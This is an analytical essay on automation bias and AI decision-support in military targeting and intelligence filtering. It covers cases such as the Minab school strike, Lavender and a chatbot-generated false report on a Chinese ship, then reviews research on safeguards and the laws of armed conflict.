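In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification in favour of their own wrong judgement. Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias.

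"Identified" may be too strong a word. A combat system can hold correct data on an aircraft's height and transponder signal without labelling it an airliner, which leaves the crew to work that out. If the crew misread correct data, a clearer display might have helped them. More trust in the system would not have, because they were not rejecting its advice.

The crew of another cruiser, the USS *Gettysburg*, made a similar error on 22 December 2024, a week after entering the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. They mistook two American F/A-18 jets for anti-ship missiles and fired at both. One jet crashed after its two aviators ejected safely, and the missile fired at the other passed within a few feet of it. The crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

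RecentlyHeard's *Navy Warship Fired On US Fighter Jets Mistaken For Enemy Missiles* relays Business Insider's account of the Navy's investigation. Early in the deployment, the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the system the *Gettysburg* used to share information with other ships and aircraft, including problems with tracking and identification. The crew had recently been fending off real missiles and drones, may have been tired, and seemed unsure whether the attack was over. The captain had a poor grasp of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it.

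The investigation nevertheless judged the decisions to shoot "wrong when measured across the totality of information available" to him, so having the right information somewhere on the ship was not enough to prevent them. The investigation therefore blames both the equipment and the people, and how to classify the mistake depends on how much each contributed. An officer who fires because a faulty system displays a jet as a missile commits an error of commission. If he has good information within reach but does not take it in, his mistake is closer to that of the *Vincennes* crew.

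### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel used two programs to find targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Gospel searches surveillance data for buildings, equipment and people that it associates with the enemy, then recommends targets to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Lavender is a database that at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men it linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group.

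Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that its target division produced 100 targets a day during the war of May 2021, compared with 50 a year previously. An after-action report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, credits the Gospel with only about 200 of the 1,500 targets struck in that war, or fewer than 20 a day. Kohavi was describing a division with hundreds of staff, so much of the increase may have come from people and other tools.

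The same after-action report found that the Gospel's training data included examples of targets but lacked examples of things that were not targets, because the military had thrown away intelligence that analysts had examined and rejected. Without those rejected cases, a program has little chance of learning to tell a command post from an ordinary house with a lot of visitors. The institute's vice president hoped that the military had since fixed this.

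Lavender became controversial in April 2024, when six Israeli intelligence officers described it to the magazine *+972* and its sister publication Local Call. They said the military approved its wide use after finding a sample of its list 90% accurate. One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names on the list in about 26 eight-hour shifts, compared with about 770 shifts at ten minutes per name.

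The Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the database as a way to cross-reference intelligence sources, and said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition. This does not fully answer the officers, who described what some analysts did rather than what the directives required. Both accounts could be accurate.

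Kahn and colleagues offer a third reading in a footnote, based on reporting from later in 2024. They think the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. This reading places responsibility on the command rather than the software, but the results are no less harmful. One of the officers who spoke to *+972* partly supports this reading. He said the program's margin of error was acceptable for junior militants because they were not worth the staff time a proper check would take.

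An invented example shows the effect of a command's choice of cut-off. Suppose a program scores every man in a district from 0 to 100 on how closely he resembles known militants.

| Cut-off | Names on the list | Wrongly listed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 80 | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| 70 | 3,500 | 800 | 23% |

When the command lowers the cut-off from 80 to 70, it adds 1,500 names, of which 600 (40%) are wrong. The error rate for the whole list is then 23%. A sample an officer took at the old cut-off would have shown 90% accuracy, a figure that would be badly out of date after the change. An analyst opening one of the new files might see nothing unusual on the screen.

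If the 90% figure held for all 37,000 names on Lavender's list, about 3,700 men were on it by mistake. The published testimony does not cover how Lavender produced its results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the figure held as the list changed. They also cannot tell from the testimony how many militants the program missed.

The two programs seem to have changed which people the military considered worth attacking. An official who had worked on targeting in earlier Gaza operations told the *Guardian* that the homes of junior Hamas members had not been targets before. He believed the military now struck suspected members' homes regardless of rank. Human staff would not have had time to investigate most junior members. Software removed that limit, but the officers also described pressure from above for more targets, which the software did not create.

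### A strike described as AI-assisted

A US air strike in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Some accounts call him the first acknowledged civilian victim of an AI-assisted air strike. "AI-assisted" means only that the military used AI somewhere in the operation. A program might have drawn a box around a building in a satellite image, suggested which aircraft to send, or sorted reports weeks earlier. The label alone doesn't show that AI contributed to his death.

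This problem affects most individual strikes. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) reviewed reported uses by the United States, Ukraine and Israel. They caution that without privileged access, it is difficult to identify the precise role a decision support system played in any particular use of force.

### The school in Minab

The best-documented case involving an AI-supported target list comes from the war with Iran. On the war's first day, 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base.

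The Pentagon has investigated the strike. Officials involved in the investigation said it found an accumulation of small decisions and several missed chances to prevent the strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

| When | Chance to correct the record | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| By 2018 | Satellite images showed dividing walls, separate entrances and a painted playground | The site kept its classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility |
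| 2019 | An analyst noticed the changes and logged them | The log was in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database |
| Before the strike | Staff prepared the list of proposed targets in Maven | Some expected the software to flag stale information |
| Before the strike | Specialists in preventing civilian harm could have reviewed the site | None did, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one |

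The site was entered into Maven under its old classification, and Maven recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. Staff used to spend hours preparing such a list, but Maven cut much of the work to several minutes. Officials also blamed the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to finalise the targets.

The staff expected Maven to flag stale records, which is the detail most relevant to filtering. This expectation fits a belief described by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, that a system drawing on many sources has already cross-checked everything. The officials could not explain where the expectation came from. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

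The absence of an alert is evidence that nothing is wrong only if the program would have raised one for a problem. Suppose 5% of target records are stale. If software checks every record and flags 80% of the stale ones, the chance that an unflagged record is stale falls to about 1%. If the software does no such check, the chance stays at 5%. A staff that wrongly believed the software was checking would expect about 10 stale records among 1,000 unflagged targets, when there would be about 50.

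People disagree about how much AI is to blame. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) quotes former military officials who told the news site Semafor that "humans — not AI — are to blame", because people had maintained the outdated data. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, also thought the missiles had simply gone to the coordinates they were given. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its flaws, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

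All of this is compatible with the account of the officials, who criticised how much some staff relied on Maven but did not claim that it had malfunctioned. Software can meet its contract's requirements and still mislead people who think it does more. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* also notes that no available report establishes that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school.

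The reason the site ranked so high is less clear. Military Times reports that Maven used Claude to rank targets semi-autonomously by strategic importance. But Central Command already considered the Revolutionary Guard's naval division a high priority, and the site's record linked it to the Guard, so a staff officer working from the same record might well have put it near the top without any software. Nothing published so far shows whether a model's score, an officer's judgement or both made this building a first-day target.

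An entirely human process could also have failed here, because evidence of a school had been visible for years and nobody had corrected the database. With more time, someone could have looked at a recent image, but they might not have done so. The officials were also unsure whether a review by civilian-harm specialists would have raised questions about the site.

After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg, whose investigation the Los Angeles Times carried, that the functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that part of the check the staff had imagined was technically possible. Whether the functions would have saved the school depends on whether they would have compared the record with newer images or found the analyst's 2019 log.

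In a separate inquiry, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September 2026 that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's 18-page report is not binding. The verification finding is relevant here because the duty to verify applies whether a person or a program proposed the target.

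The public cannot yet compare the officials' account with the Pentagon's report. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth said in October that they intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, although officials described it as nearly complete. Newspapers in several countries have repeated the findings about AI, but nearly all of their coverage relies on a single Bloomberg investigation, so their agreement adds little evidence.

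### A false report about a Chinese ship

Another incident from the same war bears most directly on how AI changes what commanders treat as urgent. In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report warned the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

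An analyst working for a US special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, the analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

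According to BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs*, the military was preparing to intercept the ship, with aircraft already in the air and armed personnel getting ready to board, when officials examined the underlying intelligence and found the mistake. They called the operation off.

This was an error of commission that nearly became irreversible. The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first, because the standard report format made a machine's unchecked guess look like finished intelligence. Readers expect a report in that format to contain an analyst's judgement of the sources, and they would probably have been more sceptical of a chatbot's answer pasted into an email.

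The original intelligence was still available, and someone eventually checked it, perhaps prompted by the prospect of boarding a Chinese ship. If they had checked it before the report circulated, no aircraft would have needed to take off.

Much about the incident is unknown, including what the ship was carrying and whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". No public inquiry has examined the case, and neither the Pentagon nor the command responded to requests for comment. Every detail comes from CNN's unnamed sources. One of them said the report "almost started a war", which is that person's opinion of what a boarding would have caused.

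The opposite mistake would have been much harder to discover. If the chatbot had described real nuclear components as machine parts, the military would not have sent aircraft, and probably nobody would have rechecked the manifest.

### The drone that set off no alarm

On 1 March 2026, the day after the Minab strike, an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. The soldiers had been sheltering in bunkers since 7 a.m. At about 9.38 a loudspeaker announced "all clear", and they took off their helmets and went back to work. The drone came through the roof about 20 minutes later.

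The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) carries the Associated Press's account of the Army's review. Neither the radar nor any other defence detected the drone, so no alarm sounded. The review concluded that the Army made "every effort" to prevent casualties and, in its unredacted parts, recommended no disciplinary action.

Some of the soldiers' sworn statements contradict that conclusion. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that, before the war, soldiers at the site had seen intelligence that put the site on an Iranian target list. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who survived the attack, complained to Congress that senior officers had ignored warnings and that the post had "no dedicated protection" against such drones. The Army had assessed that the port's role as a commercial hub would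 deter Iran from attacking it.

Because the radar failed, nobody ran for the bunkers at ten o'clock. The officers' assumption may explain why the soldiers were in a building with wooden sides, where their safety depended so heavily on an alarm. A better sensor might have saved them that morning, but it would not have made anyone act on the target list.

The announcement itself may have made things worse. "All clear" may mean only that nobody has detected a threat, but people who hear it take it to mean there is no threat.

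### What incidents cannot measure

These cases show that certain failures can happen, but not how often they do. Minab was one of more than 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the war. Nobody has published how many of the other targets' records were also wrong, so the error rate cannot be calculated. If a stale record had led to a strike on an empty warehouse, the mistake would have attracted little attention.

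Successes are also missing from the record. If Maven has ever led an officer to remove a school from a target list, the public would probably not have heard about it. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of whether such mistakes happen more or less often with AI than with human staffs alone.

Individual cases are not much better at separating causes. At Minab, the stale record, the rushed planning, the staff cuts and the reliance on Maven were all present, and an inquiry cannot change one of these while holding the others constant, as an experiment could.

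A system's failures to report something are the most likely to go uncounted. The drone strike at Port Shuaiba was recorded because it killed people, but most missed reports have less visible consequences. Matviyuk told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets his drones face, because the rest are camouflaged. He was describing drones at the Ukrainian front, not headquarters software, but an operator who saw only the automatic detections would not know about the other targets.

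The Pentagon could estimate one of the missing rates by taking a random sample of the 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war and comparing each record with images from just before the strike. If it checked 300 and found no errors, it could be reasonably confident that fewer than 1% of the records were wrong, which could still mean as many as 130 bad ones. To find out what the software had missed, it would have to sample places that never appeared on a list.

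## Safeguards: what has been tested and what rules require

Researchers have tested safeguards against bad AI advice mostly in medicine, hiring and online experiments, where people choose between a few possible answers. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies of automation bias with 19,774 participants in total. Eleven of the studies were about healthcare and five about national security. Explaining the AI's advice often failed to reduce the bias, and some explanations made people trust wrong advice more. Getting people to check the evidence themselves worked better. Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, also found mixed results and suggest that some remedies backfire because they imply the AI suits the task better than it does.

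The studies' most common measure of automation bias was how often people agreed with a wrong recommendation, so researchers know much more about remedies for wrong output than for omissions.

| Fault | Proposed remedies | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | Explanations, links to sources, confidence scores, judging before seeing the advice | Many trials with mixed results; judging first has the best support |
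| Omissions | Random checks, a view of unflagged items, a second ranking, staff who look outside the list | Almost entirely argument |
| Lost uncertainty | Fixed terms for likelihood and confidence, carried into the summary | Tests of models, but apparently no trial with commanders |
| Over-reliance | Training, warnings, practice with a system that fails | A few small trials |

### Explanations, links and confidence scores

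Heatmaps, a common kind of explanation, colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. Rezazade Mehrizi and others, whose study Romeo and Conti review, gave heatmaps to radiologists reading breast scans. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the radiologists tended to diagnose disease that was not there, probably because they concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest. This is weak evidence because the overall differences between the groups were not significant. But the pattern resembles what happened when an arrow drew scouts' attention away from a nuclear device.

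Changing the amount of detail in an AI's explanations does not reliably help people spot wrong advice. In a study of 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, the simplest explanations were the most misleading when the AI was wrong. In another study, on choosing staff, complex explanations increased mental effort and made the information harder to process. Offering several kinds of explanation did not help either.

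Vasconcelos and others ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI only when checking its answer took less effort than solving the maze alone.

This gives developers a practical standard for links to sources. A link that opens the exact sentence about guns on the valley road lets an officer check the claim in seconds. A link to a 20-page report is almost as slow to use as an ordinary search, and it may still reassure people who never open it. The students who searched for toy blocks did better when given wrong cues if they could still see a picture of the target, which also suggests that evidence should be next to the claim. But even a perfect link cannot lead the officer to a report that the summary left out.

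*Show me the evidence* (2026) separates remedies that make people consider the evidence from those that tell them how reliable the AI is. Confidence scores are the second kind. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and others in which people estimated house prices, and seeing a confidence score brought their trust closer to the model's real accuracy.

Such scores help only if they are accurate, and image classifiers can assign high confidence to wrong answers. House prices are also fairly stable, whereas an enemy who changes camouflage can make last month's scores misleading. In a more military task, Tatasciore and Loft had 160 students use an automated adviser to manage uninhabited vehicle missions. Feedback designed to correct their trust in the adviser did not help them.

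### Judging before seeing the advice

Another approach, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept the advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces such methods to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and a rule that a doctor must name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

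In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and her colleagues tested three ways of initially withholding an AI's suggestion from people choosing substitutes for ingredients in meals. The study had 199 participants. The suggestion appeared only if people asked for it, only after they gave their own answer, or only after a wait. When the AI was wrong, these people followed it less often than those who received an ordinary explanation. When it was right, both groups did about equally well.

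Even with this method, people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. People who already enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Users also liked the forcing versions less, so a headquarters that chose its software based on user preference might reject the safer version.

The most recent trial is by Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. It randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to three groups. One group judged each classroom problem before seeing AI advice, another saw the advice first, and the third had no AI. Participants chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, and an answer counted as correct only if both matched an expert panel's choices. Six of the 12 pieces of AI advice were sound and six were misleading.

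| Result | Judged first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct when the advice was sound | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Misleading AI advice made people who saw it before making their own judgement less accurate than the group without AI. Those who judged first did about as well as that group, so forming their own view seems to have protected them from most of the harm.

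Whether judging first is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is misleading. In the trial, it gained an average of 16.2 percentage points when the advice was misleading and lost 1 point when it was sound, so it helps overall if more than about 6% of the advice is misleading. However, the trial was too small to rule out a loss of about 12 points with sound advice. If the loss were that large, judging first would help overall only if more than 40% of the advice was misleading, and few armed forces would buy a system with that error rate.

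According to *AI Watchdog*, three forcing methods failed in a study of 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Judging before seeing the AI's opinion can also make people reluctant to change their minds. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people who spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it. When Cabitza and others studied radiologists and cardiologists, some who judged first clung to their own diagnosis, while others came to trust the AI too much after it had agreed with them. Showing the AI's opinion first improved the doctors' overall accuracy but misled them more when the AI was wrong.

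An officer who writes "no attack this week" before opening the alerts may cling to that forecast and more readily dismiss a correct alert, much as American planners dismissed correct warnings before Pearl Harbor.

Judging first is also hard to apply to a filter, because an officer who can assess one report before seeing the program's label for it can't assess 1,000 reports before seeing which ones the program put at the top. The officer could instead write down the three developments that would be most worrying that night and search for each before reading the ranked list. This would take a few minutes and would not depend on how the program ranks urgency, though nobody appears to have tested it.

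*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) raises the related objection that although forcing methods make people think, the software still explains only its own recommendation and gives no help with the alternatives. A better tool might set out the evidence for an attack beside the evidence for an exercise and leave the officer to weigh them. A US research programme called REASON, which Probasco and colleagues describe, is developing software to evaluate and challenge analysts' conclusions. This could help an analyst who has settled on an explanation too soon, as long as the software can draw on reports the analyst has not seen.

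### Finding what the software left out

In experiments on spotting objects in images, Matzen and others found that people have more trouble noticing an AI's misses than its false alarms. Experience may not solve this. Dratsch and others gave 27 radiologists wrong AI scores for breast scans. Accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. The experienced radiologists were better at rejecting a score that was too high, but made about as many errors of omission as the others. An experienced intelligence officer may likewise be good at rejecting false alerts but no better than others at noticing when the AI has missed something.

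No one seems to have tested any of the four remedies for omissions directly with intelligence staff. Random checks of unflagged reports find few missed reports on any one night, so they are useful mainly for measuring how often the program misses something.

The argument for showing what the software left out is stronger. US Navy users responded faster to threats when a display dimmed the less threatening aircraft without removing them. A headquarters could not usefully display 941 unflagged reports in full, but it could group them by place and source. A commander might then notice that the software had flagged none of the 14 patrol reports from the eastern flank, and ask why.

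Grouping also carries a risk, because readers could rely on a count of unflagged intelligence reports instead of opening any of them. When Kupfer and others had 93 people choose job candidates, those who saw one overall score for each candidate checked less than those who saw separate scores for education, skills and personality, though their decisions were no worse.

A second program that ranks reports by different criteria could find more of the missed urgent reports than random checks do. The program in the earlier example flags 9 of the 10 urgent reports among 1,000. If the second program flags 60% of the urgent reports that the first one missed and 5% of the routine reports that the first one didn't flag, the two together flag 9.6 urgent reports on average, and the officer has about 47 more routine reports to read.

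The second program is worth adding only if it differs enough from the first to catch roughly half of the urgent reports the first one misses. Here it is the better choice, because lowering the first program's threshold until it too flagged 9.6 urgent reports would add about 69 routine ones, compared with 47 for the second program. If the second program found only 40% of the missed reports, lowering the threshold would get the same result with about 35 extra routine reports. A second language model might not find half of the missed reports if it tends to omit the same things as the first. A simple rule, such as showing the newest report from every unit, might find enough of them.

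This comparison assumes that most missed reports score only a little below the threshold. But some will be unlike anything in the program's training data and score so low that no practical threshold would catch them, which is the best reason for having a second ranking.

The last remedy is to give an officer the job of looking outside the list. This extends the US doctrine that already recommends devil's advocates. A person can follow a hunch that no program has criteria for. But the job produces nothing visible on most nights, so it is easy to cut. Central Command's civilian-harm team, for example, had shrunk before the Minab strike.

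### Keeping likelihood and confidence in the summary

A language model can change "possibly" to "is" when it rewrites a report, and telling it to preserve uncertainty only partly solves the problem. A more reliable design would store likelihood and confidence in fixed terms outside the text that the model rewrites. The software would copy "unlikely, low confidence" into the summary unchanged, and a simple check could reject any summary whose terms differed from the original.

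If one report says that an attack is unlikely and another says it is likely, the software cannot copy both terms into a single field. It has to show the disagreement or leave the judgement to an analyst. Fixed terms also do not show whether three reports came from one weak source, so that information needs its own field.

The benefit of the fixed terms to readers is still an assumption. A trial could give officers summaries that differ only in whether they use the fixed terms, then ask how likely an attack was and what they would do about it. Yan's results are a reason to expect some benefit, because people became overconfident when they read fluent but misleading advice. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 32 percentage points among people who saw the advice before judging, and by 17 points among those who judged first.

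### Training with a system that fails

In Kupfer and others' hiring experiment, participants who learned that the AI could make mistakes checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and thorough checking was associated with better decisions. Stressing that participants were responsible for the outcome made no significant difference. Armed forces often answer worries about AI by saying that the commander remains accountable. Accountability may be right for other reasons, but there is little evidence that it makes people check an AI's recommendations more thoroughly.

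How much people rely on an AI also depends on when they see its mistakes. Nourani and others studied 116 people who saw an AI's strengths and weaknesses in different orders. Those who saw its strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. A supplier's demonstration usually shows the system at its best, so officers should probably see it fail early in their training. They then need enough practice with correct output to avoid algorithm aversion.

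Training for staff who use AI to filter reports should include cases where the program fails to flag something urgent. An instructor could plant an urgent report that the program ranks near the bottom, let the staff finish their briefing, and then show them what they missed. A course with only false alarms would teach officers to doubt the alerts they see, but not that the program can also rank urgent reports too low. No trial seems to have compared the two kinds of course.

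Training on one system can also create misplaced trust in another. Duan and others had 45 people work on reconnaissance photographs with what they believed was an AI. Participants tended to carry trust from one AI to the next, but not from one human colleague to another. Officers who had learned when to trust Claude inside the Maven Smart System may have brought the same expectations to its replacement. A change of model is a good reason to repeat the training.

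CSET recommends several measures that would support this:

- Commanders should decide when, where and in what circumstances staff may use a decision-support system, and change its settings as conditions change.
- Operators should have thorough training, with an examination for those involved in lethal operations.
- Units should renew their certification regularly and share performance figures with outside testers.
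- Each unit should have an officer responsible for AI, who records the system's flaws and its users' mistakes.

These recommendations are sensible, but CSET bases them on an analysis of the risks and offers no trial results. An incident log cannot include missed reports that nobody noticed, so a unit would also need random checks or planted reports.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that well-designed interfaces, training and certification could at least partly address automation bias. They would give language models narrow jobs, such as preparing a version of a document that partner countries are allowed to see, and would keep retraining both the software and its users. They also warn that forces may think less critically and cope badly when the software fails. Staffs could guard against this by occasionally preparing a briefing without the software.

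### The cost in time

Armed forces buy these systems largely to save time, and most of the safeguards use up some of the time saved. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* notes that too much interruption can tire people, lower their performance and reduce their trust.

In the example of 1,000 reports, reading everything at three minutes each would take 50 hours, and reading the 59 flagged reports takes about three. Spending an extra minute judging each flagged report before seeing the program's label would add an hour, and the second ranking would add nearly two and a half. The total is a little over six hours, which is twice the work without safeguards but about an eighth of the 50 hours. Two officers could do it overnight. The safeguards add far less time than the software saves, unless the headquarters has already cut its staff to the minimum or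 promised its commander an answer in minutes.

A headquarters could also reserve its slowest checks for items that might lead it to move forces or start an attack. This protects against a false alert about enemy guns, but not against the program wrongly ranking a report as routine, so quicker checks still have to cover the rest of the queue.

Time pressure can increase over-reliance on AI. Cao and others found that people with less time for their final decision followed the AI's suggestion more closely, while those given longer to study the problem first trusted their own judgement more. The effect was weaker in a task that required more reasoning.

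Users are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that AI may not save as much time or effort on simple tasks as people expect, and that using it makes their estimates worse. Intelligence work is often complex, and software that sorts thousands of pages must save a lot of reading. But for small jobs, such as tidying a paragraph, a headquarters should time the whole process, including the checks, before assuming that AI saves time.

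### Which rules cover filtering

Rules about military AI mostly concern weapons, so software that only decides what a commander reads often falls outside them.

The broadest exception is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of countries have endorsed. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. It covers military AI in general, including tools that summarise or rank. But it is not legally binding, and a state could provide the training without measuring what its software misses.

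The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, revised in the same year, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive mentions pointing operators to possible targets and ranking targets by priority, but as functions of a weapon. A program that drafts the morning briefing is not part of a weapon, even if the briefing leads to an attack. Maven is harder to classify because it suggests which weapons to use and sends orders but does not fire anything.

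The UN's group of governmental experts works on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. A decision-support system is outside that subject as long as a person makes the selection, even if the system's ranking strongly influences that person. A treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore leave most AI filtering of intelligence unregulated.

Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI memorandum of 9 January 2026 affects filtering mainly by improving access to data. In a passage quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, he orders every part of the department to list its data and how to access it, at all classification levels. This could prevent omissions like the one before the Minab strike, when an analyst's note about the site was not in the main intelligence database. But better access also means that more material goes through the software, and the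 quoted passage does not cover checks on what the software leaves out.

Civilian law does not provide the missing safeguards. Ruschemeier and Hondrich, cited by Romeo and Conti, argue that the European Union's data-protection law and AI Act do not adequately address automation bias in decisions that people and AI make together. The AI Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes.

Wood and colleagues argue that regulators should write rules for specific types of system rather than for "AI" as a whole. They treat software that processes intelligence separately from software that nominates targets, because the two raise different problems. A rule for intelligence software could then require tests for omissions and lost caveats, which would make little sense for a drone's guidance system. But products such as Maven both process intelligence and nominate targets, so the rule would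 have to depend on the function being used rather than the product's name.

### Whether existing duties are enough

The law of armed conflict already requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran applied this duty to the Minab strike.

People who want new rules argue that the duty to verify targets assumes that someone can weigh the evidence. They say that if software has already chosen and reworded that evidence, an officer may check the target conscientiously and never see the reason for doubt. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, has long argued that AI should support the human judgement the law requires and not replace it, which implies that a signature at the end of the process is not enough.

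One argument against a new rule is that existing duties already cover the problem, since a commander who relies on untested software, or ignores an obvious reason to check it, has not done everything feasible. A new rule could also quickly go out of date or discourage the use of software that would have found the school. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point to research on how AI could help prevent civilian harm, and think the overall effect will depend largely on the quality of the systems and of human oversight. Wood and colleagues cite Fritz's defence of deferring to decision-support systems under certain conditions.

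The two sides disagree about what a commander can be expected to know. The law generally judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Suppose a report identifying the target as a school was 800th in the queue. If that report counts as available, the commander is responsible for reading more than anyone could. Otherwise, by ranking the report so low, the software has in effect reduced what the commander has to know.

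*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, which the article links to negligence by the operator, a person relies on a system's advice, or on the absence of an alert, without looking at contrary evidence that is easy to reach. In the strong form, the person knows about the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. An officer who ignores a link to a contrary report beside the summary fits the weak form, but one whose software has buried the report does not, because the evidence was not easy to reach. The fault then lies more plausibly with whoever set the threshold or put the system into service without finding out how much it missed.

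Existing law could cover those people if courts and military lawyers treated testing the filter as one of the feasible precautions before an attack. This would not need a new treaty, as defenders of existing duties rightly say. But someone would still have to specify who does the testing, how often, and how many missed reports are too many. Neither the duty to verify nor a general call for training specifies any of this.

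The duty to verify also applies only to attacks. If software gives a drone warning too low a priority and soldiers die in their own command post, the law on choosing targets does not cover the error. Protection against missed warnings depends on the force's own procedures.
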